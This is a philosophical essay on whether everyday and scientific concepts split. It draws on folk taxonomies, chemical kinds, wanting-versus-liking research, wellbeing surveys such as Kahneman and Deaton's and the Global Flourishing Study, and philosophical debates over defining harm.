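Machery has also argued for dropping or reforming the term "representation" in the brain sciences. In 2023 he and Luis Favela gave researchers descriptions of an imaginary brain-imaging experiment and asked how far they agreed with statements about it. The researchers agreed or disagreed more strongly with statements about whether a neuron "responds to" faces than with statements about whether its activity "represents" faces. Favela and Machery concluded that researchers are unsure what counts as a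 representation and that the term is not useful.

*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026), a preprint, objects that this conclusion does not follow. Philosophers usually study a scientific term by asking how to define it or what it applies to, but scientists also use terms to frame questions and borrow methods. Researchers who study false information have learned from treating it as a virus, because it let them use models from epidemiology. None of them thinks false information is literally a virus, and a survey asking whether it is one would not show why the comparison helps.

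The preprint's objection is sound within limits, but "virus" is an easy case because nobody takes it literally. "Memory" or "gene" can suggest good questions and still mislead people who assume it names one thing. The objection also barely weakens Taylor and Vickers's argument, which is based on misunderstandings between researchers, not on whether a term sorts things neatly.

The preprint recommends experiments that measure how a term affects people's reasoning. It describes a 2010 study in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told some people about the mechanism of a made-up system and others about its functions, then asked both groups what caused what. Those told about the mechanism seemed to look for something that passed from cause to effect, while those told about functions seemed to ask whether the effect would have happened without the cause. To test part of Cowie's claim that loose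 terms help research, researchers could give scientists the same problem in either a loose or a precise vocabulary and compare how well they solve it.

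## How often do everyday categories split?

Jade, heat, memory, consumption, diabetes and the gene all split, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often splits happen. People wrote about them at length only because they split, and nobody writes the history of a category that didn't, such as "spoon". Suppose 20 everyday categories have split so far. That is 40 per cent if there were 50 categories to begin with and 2 per cent if there were 1,000, but the list of famous examples would look the same either way.

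A count of known splits can also be too low, because it misses splits that scientists haven't discovered yet. A count made in 1700 would have listed heat as unsplit.

### Taylor and Vickers's prediction

In *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, Taylor and Vickers argue that many more terms will split. They list ten that researchers increasingly think have several meanings, none of them privileged: species, acid, intelligence, race, consciousness, attention, health, memory, scientific explanation and scientific method. They add ten cases that are more controversial, including life, probability, chemical bond and natural kind. Taylor and Vickers ask why, given how varied these concepts are, any other important concept in science should be immune. They call this induction "crude" but think it gives their prediction reasonable support.

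The list has the same selection problem as the famous cases, because it does not show how many terms they considered. People without training commonly use only about seven of the twenty terms, such as health, intelligence and life. The rest belong mainly to science and philosophy, where people are much more likely to argue about definitions.

Their explanation of why terms split is more useful. It has three steps:

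1. Definitions fail. "Bachelor" looks easy to define, but if it means an unmarried man, then the Pope is a bachelor. Researchers end up with several definitions, all of which have counterexamples.
2. Researchers start to judge definitions by their use. On one account, to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law of nature. You can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. An account based on causes handles this case well, so it is worth keeping even if it fails elsewhere.
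3. Several definitions prove useful. Defining a species as a group that interbreeds is no help with organisms that reproduce asexually, for which biologists need a definition based on ancestry. But interbreeding has been so important in evolution that they need the other definition too.

Taylor and Vickers think that practically no word has a satisfactory definition, so the third step, rather than the first, has to distinguish the terms that split from those that don't. In their view, scientists introduce a term when they know only a few of the relevant phenomena, and later extend it to new ones that are closely related but slightly different. "Boiled egg" doesn't split because nobody uses it to explain several different things. They add in a footnote that nothing about the concept itself prevents a split, and that it would split if researchers came to rely on it in this way.

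This explanation fits "gene" and "species" well but hardly fits "jade". No theory depended on jade when Damour analysed it. The category split because carvers had used two materials, which they would have done even if nobody had tried to define the word. A category can therefore split even when no theory depends on it, and the argument about definitions gives no estimate of how often that happens.

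### Counting the names of plants and animals

A better estimate would start from a list of categories drawn up without knowing which would split. Anthropologists have made such lists for plants and animals by asking people to name all the ones they know, then identifying the species each name covers. Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven studied the plant names of Tzeltal speakers in southern Mexico, and many later researchers have used Berlin's terms to compare folk and scientific names. A name matches if it covers exactly one species. A name that covers several species under-differentiates and is a candidate for a split. Two or more names that cover the same species over-differentiate and are candidates for a merger.

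For *Ethnotaxonomical considerations and usage of ichthyofauna in a fishing community* (2013), Pinto, Mourão and Alves interviewed twelve fishermen in northeast Brazil, each with more than 20 years of experience. The fishermen's 162 names covered 290 species. About 40 per cent of the names matched a single species, about half covered several, and about 10 per cent referred to a species that also had another name.

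Other studies have found very different rates. In *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, Liu (2013) recorded the plant names used by 56 herders in Inner Mongolia. In *The “Hidden Diversity” of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil*, Cavalcanti and Albuquerque (2013) took the names of medicinal plants from city markets and looked them up in 55 earlier surveys of the region.

| Study | What the names covered | Number of names | Names matching one species |
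|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | sea animals, one Brazilian beach | 162 | 65 (40%) |
| Liu | wild plants, one Mongolian reserve | 146 | 78 (53%) |
| Cavalcanti and Albuquerque | medicinal plants, one Brazilian state | 138 | 89 (64%) |
| Cavalcanti and Albuquerque | medicinal plants, all of northeast Brazil | 165 | 41 (25%) |

The last two rows come from the same study and share most of their names. Across the whole region, the name *quebra-pedra* ("stonebreaker") covers nine species. This is probably partly because people in different places use the same name for different plants, which is ordinary ambiguity and not a mixed concept. But the plants reach the same city markets, often as chopped bark or dried leaves, and Cavalcanti and Albuquerque warn that replacing one species with another could make a remedy less safe or effective. Splitting the category would correct the kind of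 mistake a buyer makes by trusting a remedy because a different species once worked.

### What counts as a match?

A name that covers several species is not always a candidate for a split. The Mongol herders call two species of birch *husu*. Much of what they learn about one species will hold for the other, and botanists also group the two together, in the genus *Betula*. The herders' category is coarse, but it doesn't need to be split. Among the Brazilian fishermen's names, 49 covered several species within a genus. Another 38, about 23 per cent of all their names, covered species from different genera and are better candidates for a split.

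The herders' word *zhanggu* crosses biological boundaries. With various modifiers, it applies to cocklebur, thorn apple, stickseed, puncture vine and water chestnut, which belong to five different families but all have spiny fruits. People eat water chestnuts, but thorn apples are poisonous, so it would be dangerous to assume that one *zhanggu* is safe to eat because another is. The modifiers suggest that the herders know this.

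The usual way of comparing folk and scientific categories makes them seem to agree more than they do. Poncet, Vogl and Weckerle (2015), in *Folkbotanical classification*, note that researchers usually compare only categories based on the organisms' own characteristics, such as shape or smell, and leave out those based on use or symbolic meaning. Scientific classification relies on similar characteristics, so the comparison excludes many of the folk categories most likely to disagree with it, such as "weed" or "fodder". When Poncet and colleagues asked Swiss farming families to sort plants, the families also grouped them by habitat and edibility.

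Researchers can also find more matches by counting matches at any taxonomic level. *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa* reports that three of nine Zulu names correspond perfectly to scientific groups, but these groups are genera or families, not species.

Liu reports a "correspondence" of 82 per cent, although only 53 per cent of the names matched a single species or variety. The higher figure equals the number of scientific groups divided by the number of names (120 ÷ 146), which is a poor measure of agreement. If people had nine names for one species and one name shared by nine other species, the ratio would be 100 per cent, but no name and species would match one to one.

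Studies even differ in how they count names. *Whales, dolphins or fishes?*, a study of 70 Brazilian fishers, counts *jibarte* and *jubarte* as two names for one species, the humpback whale, and classes this as over-differentiation, while Pinto and colleagues list *aniquim* and *anequim* as one name that matches one species.

These problems make it hard to give a single rate even for living things, though a substantial minority of their names seem to mix quite different species. Other categories may well split more often. Species tend to be distinct because they mostly don't interbreed, and fishermen and herders handle them every day, so people should find species easier to sort correctly than diseases or kinds of memory.

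### Gold and water

Gold has stayed whole. Chemists now define it as the element whose atoms have 79 protons, and this definition picks out much the same stuff that people had long called gold. But the elements as a group came close to splitting. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, describes what happened after the discovery of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 turned out to be an average of two isotopes:

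0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

In the 1930s Ida Noddack proposed counting each isotope as a separate element, which would have made about 260 elements. Chemists kept defining elements by their number of protons, because that number affects how an atom reacts far more than its weight does. The heavier chlorine isotope, for example, reacts only about 1 per cent more slowly than the lighter one. Noddack's proposal would not have split natural gold, which consists of a single isotope.

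Hydrogen is a harder case. Heavy water, which contains the hydrogen isotope deuterium, slows some processes in the body by a factor of six or seven, enough to kill fish. LaPorte imagines scientists who leave Earth before anyone has discovered isotopes and land on a planet with lakes of heavy water. When fish from Earth die in it, they conclude that it isn't water, while their colleagues at home discover isotopes and decide that it is. As with "jade", LaPorte thinks earlier use had left the question open, so the travellers have made no mistake. Hendry disagrees, arguing that chemists since Lavoisier had used the names of elements to explain how substances behave, which already made the number of protons the relevant property. This is a good reason for chemists to count heavy water as water, but less clearly a reason for people who keep fish to do so.

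Even pure water is more than a collection of H2O molecules. A few of the molecules break up into ions, which let the water conduct electricity, and many others link into short-lived chains. Hendry still defines water by its H2O molecules, but he treats them as ingredients, some of which get used up like the eggs in a cake. In *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, Häggqvist (2022) replies that most of water's striking properties, such as its high boiling point, depend on how the particles interact, which varies with temperature and pH. Neither view is a reason to split water, because the ions and chains constantly form and break up in every sample. They are not separate kinds of water in the way that nephrite and jadeite are separate kinds of jade.

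The everyday category of water follows the chemistry only loosely. Tea is nearly all H2O, but people don't call it water. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, found that people's beliefs about how much H2O a liquid contains do not account well for whether they call it water. Weisberg (2006), in *Water is not H2O*, argues that no single chemical kind matches the everyday word.

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people about XYZ, the water-like liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth. People tended to agree that XYZ is water in one sense but not truly water in another. If "water" has two criteria, appearance and composition, it may have remained a single category partly because no such liquid exists on Earth, so people haven't had to choose between them.

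### Fish

Biologists who classify animals by ancestry no longer treat fish as a proper group, because some fish, such as lungfish, are more closely related to cows than to salmon. A group that included every descendant of the first fish would also include frogs, birds and people.

Cooks and fishers still use the category "fish". The Brazilian fishermen even include whales, dolphins and manatees, which live in the same places as fish and have similar bodies. But they distinguish sharks and rays from other fish by features such as their fins, scales and teeth. The word "fish" is useful for describing what lives in the sea and how it swims, but people can't reliably infer an animal's ancestry from it or, if it includes whales, whether the animal must come up for air.

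### When categories merge

Science also joins categories that people had kept apart, as doctors did when they found the same bacillus in scrofula and consumption. *Learning Conceptual Change* credits Newton with uniting Aristotle's natural motions, such as the circling of the planets, with violent motions, such as a throw. In Newton's theory, gravity both bends the path of a thrown stone and keeps the planets in their orbits. Carey instead credits Galileo with merging natural and violent motion, and also with splitting the old notion of speed into average and instantaneous velocity. Both concepts are needed to describe a dropped stone, which after one second is moving at about 9.8 metres per second but has averaged only half that speed.

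In the eighteenth century, experimenters showed that lightning is an electrical discharge, like the small sparks they made in the laboratory. Chemists found that diamond and graphite are both carbon, with the atoms bonded in different ways. Jewellers still need the word "diamond", so merging categories, like splitting them, can leave the old words in use.

In the Brazilian fish study, the fishermen grouped different species under one name more often than they gave one species several names. Names of the first kind were about five times as common as the second, or about twice as common if we count only those that covered more than one genus.

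### What seems to predict a split

Four features recur in the categories that split, but each also appears in a category that survived.

| Feature | Categories that split | A category that survived |
|---|---|---|
| The members are alike only on the surface | jade, consumption | Pyrites looks like gold, but people excluded it as false gold. |
| People had observed only a narrow range of cases | heat, Newtonian mass | Heavy water widened the range, but chemists still call it water. |
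| One word had several jobs | gene, species | "Chlorine" names both a green gas and a component of salt. |
| A new instrument or test arrived | heat, diabetes | Better measurements revealed isotopes, but chemists kept the elements whole. |

This is a summary of cases, not a tested law. Most of the cases are famous because they split, and it is easy to find common features once the outcomes are known. The features also overlap, since a new instrument often widens the range of cases people can observe.

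A proper test would start with a random sample of nouns from, say, a 1750 dictionary. Judges would rate each noun for the four features, and other researchers would then check which categories had split. The judges would need to be unaware of the later science, but it would be hard to find adults who didn't already know, for example, that whales aren't fish.

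## Is wellbeing one thing?

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself, not only as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something good only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions pleasure and friendship as things that might be good in themselves. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme but acknowledges that it has become standard.

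Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the one with the most pleasure and the least pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Suppose Anna could live any of three lives. In the first, she is cheerful every day because she believes, wrongly, that her friends love her. In the second, she completes a catalogue of her city's lamp posts, which is what she has always wanted most, but the work is dull and lonely. In the third, she has devoted friends and becomes an expert on medieval history, but she takes little pleasure in either and never much wanted them. A hedonist would choose the first life for her, a desire theorist the second, and many objective-list theorists the third.

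This disagreement doesn't show that wellbeing has split, because people can hold rival theories about a single thing. Boerhaave and Black disagreed about how much heat it takes to warm mercury, and Boerhaave was wrong. If hedonism is true, wellbeing is one thing and the other two groups are mistaken.

A concept can have several components without splitting. A decathlon has ten events, and a good sprinter may be a poor thrower, but the final score still has a definite meaning because the athletes agree on a table that converts each performance into points. Wellbeing could be like this if an objective-list theory is true. To show that wellbeing has split, someone would need evidence that its parts don't always occur together, that people have drawn conclusions about one part from facts about another, and that the separate parts explain and predict better than the total.

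### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge agreed and expected rats to enjoy sweet tastes less without dopamine. Rats can't describe their pleasure, but like human infants, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy dopamine in parts of some rats' brains. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that rats missing 98 to 99 per cent of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet these rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats did when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. The licking was more than a fixed reflex, because the rats gaped at the same taste after the experimenters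 trained them to dislike it.

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) concluded that dopamine does not produce the pleasure of a reward but may make the reward attractive. It calls the pleasure "liking" and the attraction "wanting". Other experiments changed each separately. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food or ate more of it but didn't lick their lips more. In the rats that would not eat, a drug that acts on other brain chemicals increased liking for a sweet taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) adds that injecting opioids into certain spots, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, can double or triple liking, but that dopamine never does.

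Dopamine is also needed for movement, so rats without it may want food but be unable to go and get it. An experiment described in *Dopamine in the Brain* partly rules this out. Mice engineered to lack dopamine became active when researchers gave them caffeine, and they learned where to find food in a maze. They showed this learning on a later day, after a drug had restored their dopamine. The researchers concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine but need it to seek them.

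*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) sets out a rival theory by Edmund Rolls, who considers the dissociation only "apparent". Rolls argues that genes specifying food as a goal are enough to make an animal both seek food and enjoy getting it, so genes need not specify the two separately. This explains well why wanting and liking usually go together, but not why rats that still like sugar will not go and get it, since damage can later separate two things that share an origin.

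Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, still rate milkshakes as highly as healthy people do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons delivered nothing and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

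Berridge and Robinson use "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward, not desire in the ordinary sense. An addict may feel a strong pull towards a drug, no longer enjoy it, and sincerely want to quit. A desire theorist can therefore say that only the desire to quit counts towards the addict's wellbeing. The experiments split the concept of reward, which neuroscientists had used for both the pleasure and the pull. But they also undermine how people often infer what someone enjoys from what they go after, since this works only as long as wanting and liking go together.

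### Pain that doesn't bother people

Pain also has two sides, its intensity as a sensation and its unpleasantness. *Pain and the emotional brain* (2023) notes that people's ratings of the two are often highly correlated but can diverge. For example, pain from a health condition tends to be more unpleasant.

In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues tried to change the unpleasantness of pain by suggestion. *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, a 2024 review, describes how they scanned the brains of eight people who were easy to hypnotise, while applying painful heat. Hypnosis alone had little effect on the brain's response to pain. When the researchers also suggested that the heat would be more unpleasant, or less, the volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed considerably, and so did activity in some, but not all, of the brain areas that respond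 to pain.

People under hypnosis may report what they think the experimenter wants to hear, but that alone would not obviously explain the changes in the scans. The experiment was small, and most people are harder to hypnotise than its participants. *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation* (2021) cites further evidence that suggestion can alter either side of pain, and that different brain areas are involved in each.

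Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, is a more dramatic example. People with it say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it, and they may make little effort to avoid it. A hedonist who had defined wellbeing partly as the absence of pain would have to say whether the sensation or its unpleasantness matters. The obvious answer is the unpleasantness. So a concept used to define wellbeing can split without splitting wellbeing, as long as one of the new concepts can replace the old one in the definition.

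### Money, mood and the ladder

Surveys separate two parts of wellbeing that are easy to confuse, how people feel from day to day and how they judge their lives when they think about them. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) compared the two using more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents in 2008 and 2009. People said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or stress during much of the previous day, and they rated their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

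People with higher incomes placed themselves higher on the ladder all the way up the income scale. The average rose by 0.23 from the third-highest income group to the second-highest, and by another 0.23 to the highest. Daily emotions also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

Other circumstances also affected positive feelings and ladder scores differently. The table shows each one's effect on both measures as a multiple of the effect of having a high income, which meant roughly four times as much money.

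| Circumstance | Positive feelings | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Headache the day before | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Previous day spent alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

A headache made more difference than a high income to people's feelings, but not to their ladder ratings. Kahneman and Deaton acknowledge that this comparison is a little unfair, because the questions about headaches, company and feelings all concerned the same day. But a college degree isn't tied to any particular day, and it too made much more difference to ladder ratings than to feelings. Kahneman and Deaton write in their summary, *Does Money Buy Happiness?* (2010), that emotional wellbeing and life evaluation "are not just measures of the same thing".

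The famous income threshold did not hold up well. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed US adults, who rated how they felt when prompted by phone at random moments, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average ratings rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, both above and below $80,000. The sample was not representative, but its incomes closely matched the national distribution.

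Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. Among the happiest 30 per cent, the rise became steeper above that income. The yes-or-no questions in the Gallup survey had hidden this because most people with high incomes already gave the happiest possible answers. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore in effect measured unhappiness rather than happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare such questions to a dementia test that nearly every healthy elderly patient passes, which can measure dementia but can't show which of the healthy patients is sharper.

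Income is therefore no longer a clear case of people's lives getting better by one standard while their feelings stay the same. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a July 2026 study of 33 European countries, also found that daily emotions improve with economic development when researchers measure them more carefully. In Killingsworth's data, income was still more closely related to life satisfaction (a correlation of 0.17) than to momentary feelings (0.09), but both correlations are weak.

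The low correlations between the ladder and daily emotions in the Gallup survey, all below 0.31, are also weaker evidence than they seem. One day's mood is a poor guide to how a person usually feels, and random variation in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. The Gallup survey asked about feelings on only one day. Suppose, for illustration, that reliability is 0.3 for those answers and 0.7 for the ladder. A true correlation of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.27. Asking people how happy they usually feel avoids this problem but creates another, because summing up one's feelings is a kind of evaluation. Their answers may therefore correlate more strongly with their ladder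 scores than their feelings do.

### Brazil and Sweden

Researchers who include more than feelings and life evaluation find larger differences between the parts of wellbeing. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 202,898 people in 22 countries two questions about each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Richer countries tended to score higher on financial security and life evaluation, but many of them scored lower on meaning and relationships. Older people, on average, reported more inner peace and purpose than younger people, but worse physical health.

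The overall score depends on what goes into it. Without the financial questions, Brazil averages 7.63 out of 10 and Sweden 7.04. With them, Brazil averages 7.02 and Sweden 7.10. Since the financial questions are two of the twelve, these figures imply average financial scores of about 4.0 in Brazil and 7.4 in Sweden. If *w* is the weight given to financial security, the two countries tie when Brazil's lead on everything else cancels Sweden's lead on money:

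(1 − *w*) × 0.59 = *w* × 3.4

*w* ≈ 0.15

Brazil scores higher than Sweden if financial security counts for less than about 15 per cent of the total, and lower if it counts for more. The full index gives it one sixth, or about 17 per cent. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether money is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it. They also warn against treating the averages as rankings, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. The example shows only that the order of two countries can depend on the weight given to financial security, which no survey can determine.

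Answers to the same twelve questions also provide evidence that the parts of wellbeing tend to go together. In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025) found that all twelve answers were positively correlated with one another across the whole sample. Happiness and life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.66. The weakest correlation, 0.07, was between worrying less about safety, food or housing and being able to give up happiness now for more later. The average correlation varied greatly by country. It was 0.22 in Egypt and 0.67 in Hong Kong.

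Zambelli and colleagues also compared statistical models of the answers. In one, a single general factor makes the six areas rise and fall together. Another has no general factor, only a network of direct links between the twelve answers. The network fitted better, but this is only weak evidence for a split, because the model used 61 of the 66 possible links and so was almost bound to fit well. The model with a general factor also met the usual standards for a good fit. These results don't give much reason to choose between one wellbeing and several.

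Following the same people over time would be a better test, because researchers could see whether one part of wellbeing changes while the others stay the same. The Global Flourishing Study is designed to do this. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026) report in *Cohort update* that 62 per cent of participants, who now include people in mainland China, took part in the second round.

### One word in many sciences

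The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that there is one general thing for all these researchers to measure. In her view, "wellbeing" means different things in different sciences and settings, and each needs a theory suited to the people and purposes involved. A doctor who asks about a patient's wellbeing after an operation may want to know about pain, sleep and climbing stairs. An economist comparing countries may want average life satisfaction. A social worker who asks about a child's wellbeing wants to know whether the child is safe and learning what they will need as an adult. That child could be cheerful and satisfied with life but still be doing badly by the social worker's standard.

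These people don't all realize that they mean different things by "wellbeing". They take a finding about one part of it and draw a conclusion about another, which doesn't happen with a merely ambiguous word like "bank". For example, Kahneman and Deaton discuss a published estimate that a lasting marriage is worth $100,000 a year. The estimate came from comparing people whose circumstances had differed for a long time, but readers tend to imagine the pleasure of getting a $100,000 raise, which soon fades.

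A single thing can have many measures. Early thermometers disagreed, and nobody concluded that there were several temperatures. Likewise, different questionnaires need not measure different kinds of wellbeing. This argument is weaker for feelings and life evaluation, because a college degree and a weekend affect them so differently, and two thermometers that responded to different causes would not both be measuring temperature.

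Most measures of wellbeing are correlated, which defenders of a single wellbeing can also cite as support, but distinct things can be correlated. Height and weight are, and so are heat and temperature in everyday experience, which is why people could confuse heat with temperature for so long. The correlation does matter in practice, because a charity that improves people's health will probably improve their mood as well. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, an analysis of 1.2 million people in 162 countries, found that a broad index of flourishing and the ladder were positively correlated but differed notably in many countries. Scandinavians placed themselves high on the ladder relative to their scores on the index, and Indonesians placed themselves low.

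The reply from choice is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone is offered a job that would make them prouder of their life but more miserable on most weekdays. They can't both accept it and turn it down, so they have to decide which option is better for them overall, and "wellbeing" is a natural word for what they are judging. But the need to decide doesn't show that there is a fact about how much each part of wellbeing counts. Two people could agree on every fact about the job and how each of them would feel in it, weigh the parts differently, and make opposite choices without either being mistaken.

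An objective-list theorist may answer that there is a correct way to weight the parts of wellbeing, though nobody has yet worked it out, so people who weight them differently can't all be right. Wellbeing would then have several parts that add up to a single total. Surveys and brain scans can show that feelings and life evaluations are different things, but they can't show which of them is good for a person, or how good. The evidence that the parts are distinct is fairly strong, but whether wellbeing itself has split depends partly on a question in ethics.

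Of the earlier cases, wellbeing is most like the gene, because people expect one thing to fill several roles. They expect wellbeing to be what they enjoy, what they want, what they approve of when they look back, and what others should promote on their behalf. Memory is also similar, since researchers separated wanting from liking much as they divided memory, largely through cases of brain damage. Jade and heat are weaker comparisons because lives can't be sorted like pieces of jade into those that have pleasure and those that have satisfied desires, and nobody has a rule for converting mood into meaning like Black's rule relating heat to temperature.

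The comparison fails in one respect. A geneticist can switch to a more precise word than "gene" and lose nothing, but the person with the job offer still has to decide whether to take the job after replacing "wellbeing" with "mood" and "life evaluation".

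## Is harm one thing?

Philosophers usually define harm in terms of wellbeing. On the standard account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If wellbeing is several things, then harm is too, since a new job could leave someone worse off in mood and better off in how they judge their life. But even when people agree on how well off someone is, they may disagree about whether that person has been harmed, because they don't always compare the person's situation with the same thing.

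A man who falls and breaks his leg is worse off than he was before, worse off than he would have been without the fall, and in a bad state. In easy cases like this, it doesn't matter which of the three we use to define harm. Philosophers test definitions of harm on cases where only some of the three are true.

### Worse off than what?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The standard account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one cause acts before another can.

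Another objection is that the standard account counts some failures to give a benefit as harms. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so by the standard account Batman has harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible.

A third difficulty concerns people who would not exist without the act. Suppose a couple conceive a child now, knowing that the child will have a painful condition, when they could have waited a few months and had a different, healthy child. If the child's life is still worth living, the decision has not left the child worse off, because this child would otherwise never have existed. Gardner (2014) argues that we need to explain why there still seems to be a moral reason against the decision that has to do with this child's wellbeing.

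One of the two main rival definitions says that an event harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, and the other says that it harms them if it makes them worse off than they were before. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg) and *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015) give cases that pose problems for each definition. The table shows whether each definition counts the event in each case as a harm.

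| Event | Usual verdict | Worse off than otherwise | In a bad state | Worse off than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes; otherwise he would have sprayed both. | harm | no | yes | yes |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs. | no harm | yes | no | no |
| A mother drugs her recovering son so that he stays as ill as he was. | harm | yes | yes | no |
| A billionaire loses a thousand dollars. | harm, though some disagree | yes | no | yes |
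| A magician replaces a torn-off arm with one that often hurts. | no harm | no | yes | no |
| A couple conceive the child with the painful condition. | disputed | no | yes | no |

Each definition gives at least one answer that most people would reject. The standard account also has the stranger implication that a belief can harm someone it doesn't affect. If Robin is in pain, an all-knowing being believes that he is. The being would lack this belief only if Robin were not in pain, and then Robin would be better off. The standard account therefore counts the belief as harming him.

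### Bradley's proposal to drop the word

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley set out what a good account of harm should do. Rabenberg lists his seven requirements:

1. It should give the right answers in clear cases.
2. It should allow for different sorts of beings, and not only healthy adults.
3. It should not assume that harming is wrong.
4. It should explain what all harms have in common.
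5. It should not assume a particular theory of wellbeing.
6. It should make harm something worth caring about when people think about their own interests.
7. It should make sense of moral rules against harming.

Bradley thought that the standard account failed to meet the first requirement and that no alternative had won much support. He concluded that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Johansson and Risberg take him to mean that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm to state people's reasons for not hurting others. He did not deny that people have such reasons.

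He also wrote that harm deserves to "go the way of phlogiston". But phlogiston doesn't exist, while the things in a jumble do, so harm as he describes it is more like the gardener's category of weeds.

Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing definitions doesn't show that harm is a jumble. If it were, the fix would be to add conditions joined by "or", but that could only make a definition count more events as harms, and the standard account already counts too many, as in the golf clubs case. Bradley had also suggested that people are quicker to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. Johansson and Risberg point out that this lets anyone who wants a tidy definition dismiss some awkward verdicts as moral disapproval.

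Hanna (2015) uses that explanation in *Harm* to defend the standard account. He thinks the Joker does harm Robin a little, by depriving him of the clubs. But the Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, and Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so if one of them harms Robin, the other does too. Hanna suspects that many people who resist this conclusion are misled, at least partly, by the Joker's worse motives. His argument is a good reason to treat the two alike, though someone could equally conclude that neither harms Robin.

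Hanna responds to preemption by saying that an event can harm someone in one respect without harming them overall, as a painful operation does when it saves a patient's life. The tear gas case remains a problem, however, if harm in one respect also means being worse off in that respect than otherwise. As Johansson and Risberg observe, Batman would not have been better off in any respect with gas in both eyes.

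### One kind of harm or several?

Some philosophers accept more than one kind of harm. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts both a loss of wellbeing and the presence of ill-being as harms (the last two columns of the table). Together, the two kinds give the usual verdict in every row except the magician's. Unruh also distinguishes a harm from an act of harming, and could say that the pain in the new arm is a harm even though the magician has not harmed anyone.

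Johansson and Risberg prefer a single, simpler definition, on which an event harms someone if it adversely affects their wellbeing. They compare harm to murder, which is one concept although there are many ways to murder someone. Their definition agrees with the usual verdicts, but partly because it leaves "adversely affects" unexplained. They suspect that some effects are adverse because of facts about causes, and others because of facts about what would otherwise have happened. But every murder involves a death, which anyone can check, and there is nothing similar to check when the older definitions of harm disagree.

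Philosophers are still arguing about this. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several arguments for dropping the concept and finds none convincing. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) criticises Immerman's proposal to compare what someone did to a person with doing nothing to that person. The proposal handles the tear gas case well, since the Joker could have left Batman alone.

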